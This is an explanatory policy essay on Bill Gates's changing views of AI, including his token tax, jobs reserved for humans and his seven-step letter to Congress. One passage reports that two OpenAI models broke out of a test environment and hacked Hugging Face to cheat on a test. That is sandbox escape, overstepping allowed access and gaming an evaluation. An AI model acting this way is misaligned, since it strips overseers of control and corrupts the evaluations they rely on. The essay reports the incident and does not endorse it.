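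War most clearly limits what better information can do about hunger. Farmers cannot use advice on when to sow if soldiers block the roads or they have to flee, and an accurate price forecast does not feed a city family that cannot afford food. Better information could help aid agencies send food to the right place sooner, but only if they have food to send and can get through.

The objection is less convincing for small farmers who live in peace. Many of the world's poorest people grow much of their own food and sell what they don't eat. A larger harvest gives them both food and income, so raising productivity also improves their access to food. This is the strongest argument for Gates's approach, although it depends on farmers being able to buy what the advice recommends.

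Cuts in aid have made that harder. Rich countries' development aid fell by 23.1 per cent, or about $40.8 billion, in 2025, according to Batra, Clark and Mann's *Footholds for the Future* (2026), a report the Gates Foundation helped to fund. They write that clinics, farmers' cooperatives and others lost access to medicines, seeds and fertiliser. A farmer who uses an app to choose a fertiliser may therefore be unable to get it from the cooperative that used to supply it.

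Gates wrote in January 2026 that 4.8 million children under five had died in 2025, about 200,000 more than the year before, and blamed the rise on reduced support from rich countries, as Fortune (2026) reported. It was the first annual rise this century. In modelling published a month earlier, the Gates Foundation estimated that a 20 per cent cut in health aid could cause 12.5 million additional child deaths by 2045.

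Gates replies that innovation helps each remaining dollar achieve more. At Davos that month, he told Reuters that innovation and AI could help the world get back on track, according to Rinaldi. He does not expect AI to do everything. The Chronicle reported that in his letter at the end of 2023, he based his hopes for treating malnutrition on supplements that change gut bacteria.

Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, has been more explicit about the limits, saying that efficiency gains from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). The foundation's new AI funding is about $500 million a year, a little over 1 per cent of the aid lost in 2025, and only about $50 million of it is for farming.

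## Gates's advice to lawmakers from 2024 to December 2026

In 2023 Gates told lawmakers to prepare for AI but gave them little they could turn into a bill. In December 2026 he sent the incoming Congress seven tasks for its first 100 days, including limits on which models companies may release. Congress had passed no general AI law in the meantime, and Gates had stopped believing that society would adapt to AI as it had to the personal computer.

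### What came of the forums

The forum's four hosts published their policy roadmap in May 2024. They urged Congress to work up to spending at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence, the figure Schumer had quoted after the first forum. The roadmap's health passages cover American medical research, regulation and Medicare payments, so they offer little to the poor countries Gates usually talks about. The hosts left legislation to the Senate's committees.

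Members of the 118th Congress, which sat until January 2025, introduced more than 150 bills on AI. None became law, according to *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, which cites the Brennan Center for Justice's tracker. Congress later passed at least one narrow law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes.

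A broader law has stalled partly because lawmakers disagree about whether it should override state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override some state laws, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. In August a Fortune commentary (2026) described Congress as still split, while California already required developers of the most advanced models to disclose safety information and report incidents.

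### How Gates's tone changed

In January 2024 Gates was still reassuring about jobs. He told CNN that people had once worried about what farm workers would do when farms needed fewer of them, but that new kinds of work had appeared and AI would be similar. By February 2025 he was less sure that people would be needed. He said on *The Tonight Show* that humans would not be necessary "for most things", though they would keep some activities, such as baseball, for themselves. He still presented this as mostly good news, and he expected machines to solve problems such as growing food.

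His annual letter of January 2026 was darker. He named misuse by criminals and disruption of the job market as the two main challenges, and he thought a small group using open-source AI to design a biological weapon was now a greater risk than a natural pandemic. The big change in tone came on 26 August 2026, when he posted the nearly 6,000-word essay *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026) on Gates Notes. He wrote that AI would be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". The Boston Global Forum, a think tank that supports his call for action, described the essay as his most urgent statement on the subject.

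Gates gave his reasons in a New York Times interview, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also published as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). He said AI had improved much faster than he expected. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, especially shocked him because coding is the subject he knows best, and he now considered such tools better at it than he was. Only the two advances he had praised in his March 2023 essay had stunned him as much.

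His other reason was the industry's behaviour. Companies had once said that certain milestones would require more caution, such as AI escaping its creators' control or producing recipes for biological weapons. Gates thought they had passed these milestones without slowing down. He said executives were very worried in private but kept quiet because they needed to raise money.

Gates gave no specific example of an escape in the essay, but Fortune (2026) cites one from the month before. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. The incident supports his claim about the milestone. His claim about what executives say in private is harder to check because he did not name them.

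### Why the personal computer is a bad guide

In July 2023, Gates used the spread of personal computers as evidence that workers could adapt to AI. By December 2026, he was calling that comparison "totally misleading" in *My open letter to Congress about AI*.

Personal computers carried out instructions, but Gates thinks AI can reason like a person and will soon be substantially better than people at most tasks. In the letter, according to Times of Oman's *'The stakes could not be higher'* (2026), he explained that AI can also spread faster because it runs on machines offices already own and understands ordinary language, whereas offices had to buy personal computers and train people to use them.

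When machines replaced farm workers, factories and offices could hire them. Gates told the Times that AI, by contrast, will affect so much of the economy at once that no industry will have room for people who lose their jobs in another. He therefore considers mass job losses inevitable if governments do nothing.

This is a good reason to distrust the old precedents, but it does not show how many jobs will be lost or when. AI could do much of the work in an occupation and leave the rest to people, and customers may prefer a person even when a machine can do the job. Gates conceded in December that the effect was still small relative to the whole labour market. He argued that Congress should act anyway, because it will be too late to prepare once the losses are large.

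### A tax on AI and jobs for humans only

Gates suggested taxing robots as early as 2017. In August 2026 he extended the idea to AI with a "token tax". Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies often charge business customers by the token, so a government could tax each token. Gates wanted the tax to make replacing people more expensive and to fund help for those who lose their jobs.

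Gates argued that the current tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", as Pringle (2026) reported in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*. For example, an American employer pays payroll tax on a clerk's wages but not on the software that replaces the clerk.

The tax's two purposes, raising money and saving jobs, conflict. Suppose a clerk costs a company $50,000 a year and AI can do the same work for $5,000. Even if a tax doubled the price of AI, it would still be $40,000 cheaper than the clerk, so the government would collect $5,000 but save no job. If AI cost $45,000, the same tax would save the job but raise nothing. A token tax would therefore mainly protect jobs in which AI is only slightly cheaper than people. It would also make AI more expensive for hospitals and schools that did not plan to dismiss anyone, unless lawmakers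 exempted them.

Gates also wanted the law to keep some jobs for people, an idea he called "Human Reserved". He said a job could be reserved because the work is deeply personal, like caring for someone, or because the people who do it are unlikely to find other employment. The personal nature of the work could justify a permanent rule. Workers' poor job prospects would justify protecting them until they retire, but are a weak reason to stop a hospital or a haulage firm from automating a job that nobody holds any more.

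In the December letter he added teaching to the list, writing that AI should support teachers, not replace them. Such a rule makes most sense where there are enough teachers. Gates's hopes for Africa depend partly on software helping people who would otherwise see no doctor. A ban on automated medical advice there would protect few jobs and leave those people without help.

### Pandemics, cyberattacks and "No, thanks!"

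Gates's starkest warning in the Times interview was that just a few people with access to advanced AI might be able to develop a new pathogen. He therefore wanted governments to review any AI system that someone could use to design molecules and start a pandemic, and he offered to debate anyone who opposed making these reviews mandatory.

Gates was dumbfounded that the White House and industry leaders were developing voluntary measures at the time. "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented?" he said. "No, thanks!" His objection is easy to understand in the case of a pathogen. Competition discourages companies from taking care, as Schumer had argued in 2023, and one company's mistake could harm the whole world.

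Gates argued in the August essay that national rules would not be enough because countries would "still be exposed to risks that cross borders", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*. He called for an international organisation alongside national ones. He told the Times that new agreements should set clear criteria for monitoring and restricting extreme risks such as bioterrorism.

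He repeated the warnings through the autumn. In September he said AI could cause "a billion deaths" (Knox, 2026, *Bill Gates says AI could cause 'a billion deaths'*). In October he called cyberattacks the most imminent threat and said the risk of AI getting out of control was still years away (Digital Journal, 2026, *Bill Gates warns cyberattacks most imminent AI threat*). His immediate concern was "bad people" using existing systems that have no safeguards. At an Axios event on the eve of the December letter, he predicted that significant cyberattacks would happen every week for years (Bragg, 2026, *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality*).

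### Gates as a messenger

Gates conceded to the Times that his wealth and his record at Microsoft might make him a flawed messenger. In 2000, a federal court found that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly while he ran it. His standing had suffered again in 2026, when newly released emails drew attention to his dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and he answered a House committee's questions for six hours in June. He argued that he was still well placed to speak about AI because he understood the technology and no longer had a company's profits to protect.

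Gates avoided criticising Microsoft or any other company by name, and his foundation runs programmes with both OpenAI and Anthropic. But a token tax and mandatory reviews would cost those companies money, so his main proposals are hard to explain as favours to them. His December proposal on open models is easier to explain that way, because it would restrict competitors of companies that keep their models closed.

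### The seven steps

On 4 December 2026, Gates published his letter to the members of the 120th Congress, who take office in January 2027. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, called it a rare request from him for specific domestic laws. The steps appear here in Gates's order, as listed by Stan (2026) in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*.

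1. Members and their staff should use AI themselves to summarise bills, compare versions, analyse budgets and help constituents claim federal benefits. Congress could mostly do this by changing its own office rules and budgets. Gates expects it to save time and also to teach lawmakers about the technology they have to regulate, according to The News International's *Bill Gates sets out seven priorities for AI policy in US* (2026).

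2. Congress should pay for trials of AI in public services that agencies could start within six to twelve months. They would replace old government software and make it easier to enrol for benefits. Lawmakers would have to require a proper evaluation of each trial and make sure that people can still get help from a human.

3. The executive branch should have one body with the authority to direct AI policy across federal agencies, set independent safety benchmarks and recruit experts. Congress would have to decide which powers to take from existing agencies. It would also have to protect the body's independence if it wanted strict rules to survive a president who opposes them.

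4. To prepare for job losses, Congress should fund better data on which jobs AI is replacing, pay for retraining on a large scale and consider tax changes that favour employment. Gates argued that only the federal government could act on the necessary scale, and cited the Depression, the education of veterans after the Second World War and the Covid pandemic, according to Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*. Lawmakers would also have to choose which jobs, if any, to reserve for humans.

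5. Developers of the most advanced models should have to give the government their safety evaluations before release, covering biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would also report serious incidents in a standard form. Congress would have to define which models count, give a regulator power to enforce the rules, and ban the release of sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove the safeguards.

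6. Federal standards should protect children who use AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or partners. Congress would have to require age checks and ban designs meant to replace human relationships. The second rule would be hard to write, since a court would need some way to tell such a design from a chatbot that is merely friendly.

7. Congress should strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, including an early warning system that uses AI. Gates also wants incentives for replacing vulnerable software written by people with more secure code written by AI. Lawmakers could offer grants for this or make it a condition of government contracts.

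The fifth step goes furthest beyond what Gates told lawmakers in 2023. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, users can retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. A ban on removable safeguards would therefore stop companies from publishing their most powerful models this way, unless someone invents safeguards that survive retraining. Gates had reportedly raised the risks of such models at the forum, and three years later he clearly wanted to restrict them.

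A US ban would not bind a foreign laboratory that publishes its model online. Gates partly addressed this by asking for an international framework that includes cooperation with China on cyberattacks and bioterrorism. He wanted progress by the time President Trump hosts the 2027 G7 summit, although China is not a G7 member.

Fried also reports that Gates endorsed recent proposals by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. As long as Congress writes and enforces the rules, this endorsement is consistent with his rejection of self-regulation, but lawmakers would still have to check whether rules proposed by the leading companies would also keep out smaller ones.

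### 2023 and 2026 compared

| Subject | Gates in 2023 | Gates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | AI could save children's lives, help farmers and teach mathematics | He still expects large gains in medicine, education and farming, but says that innovation "may be a net negative" |
| Jobs | Retraining and support would help workers adapt, as offices had adapted to computers | Mass losses are inevitable without action; tax AI and reserve some jobs for people |
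| Catastrophic risk | Criminals and bioterrorists were a concern; loss of control was possible but no more urgent than before | A few people could cause a pandemic; loss of control is still years away, but developers should test for it |
| Promises by companies | Companies should protect privacy, reduce bias and prevent misuse; he proposed no US regulator to make them | Self-regulation is unacceptable for the most dangerous systems |
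| The government's task | Build expertise, write informed laws, support workers and fund AI for the poor | Create a central body, see safety evaluations before release, enforce limits and negotiate with other countries |
| Speed | He opposed a six-month pause | He would prefer slower progress |

Gates changed his mind most about jobs, where he now rejects the historical comparison that had reassured him. His view of AI escaping control has changed less than the headlines about a billion deaths suggest, because he mainly fears people who use AI as a weapon. He already worried about such people in 2023, when he concluded that defenders should keep building AI, and he now also wants to limit what attackers can download.

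The letter's sentence "We want to maximize the benefits and prevent the problems" closely resembles the post Gates wrote the day after the forum. This time he added that doing so would be much easier if the technology were advancing more slowly. Fried quotes him as saying he had always wanted innovation to go as fast as possible, but that with AI "my feelings are different".

Hunger is less prominent in the letter than in Schumer's account of the forum. Times of Oman, which quotes the letter at length, lists health care, education and clean energy among the benefits Gates described, but not food. The difference in audience may explain this, since Gates was asking Congress for laws that protect Americans.

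### Critics

Bishop (2026), in *‘I am very concerned’*, lists the three remedies in Gates's August essay: new national and global institutions, jobs reserved for humans, and a tax on AI and robots. Oren Etzioni (2026), a computer scientist, responded in *Etzioni on AI* on the day Gates published the essay. He accepted much of Gates's diagnosis, agreeing that AI is displacing young workers first and eroding the tax base that pays for the safety net. But he argued that two of the three remedies would fail, and proposed an alternative.

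Etzioni's point about the tax base makes the revenue from a token tax more important, regardless of its effect on jobs. Governments raise much of their money from wages, so job losses would reduce their income just as more people needed help. A tax on company profits could also fill that gap, and it would not charge a school for every question a pupil asks an AI tutor. But it would do less to discourage companies from replacing their staff.

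David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, attacked the warning about a billion deaths. Terzo (2026), in *Silicon Valley Investor David Sacks Torched Bill Gates*, describes his reply as questioning whether any regulation could work. That objection is serious for a rule against bioterrorism, since an attacker may need only one model that escapes the rule. It is weaker against the rest of the plan, because reporting incidents, checking the biggest developers and defending hospitals against cyberattacks can all reduce harm without stopping every criminal.

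Others want Congress to go further. In the week of the letter, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, demanded an immediate pause on developing and deploying advanced AI systems that pose catastrophic risks. Gates's seven steps do not include a pause, so a company that handed over its safety evaluations and kept its safeguards in place could keep training more powerful models unless the regulator he wants stopped it.
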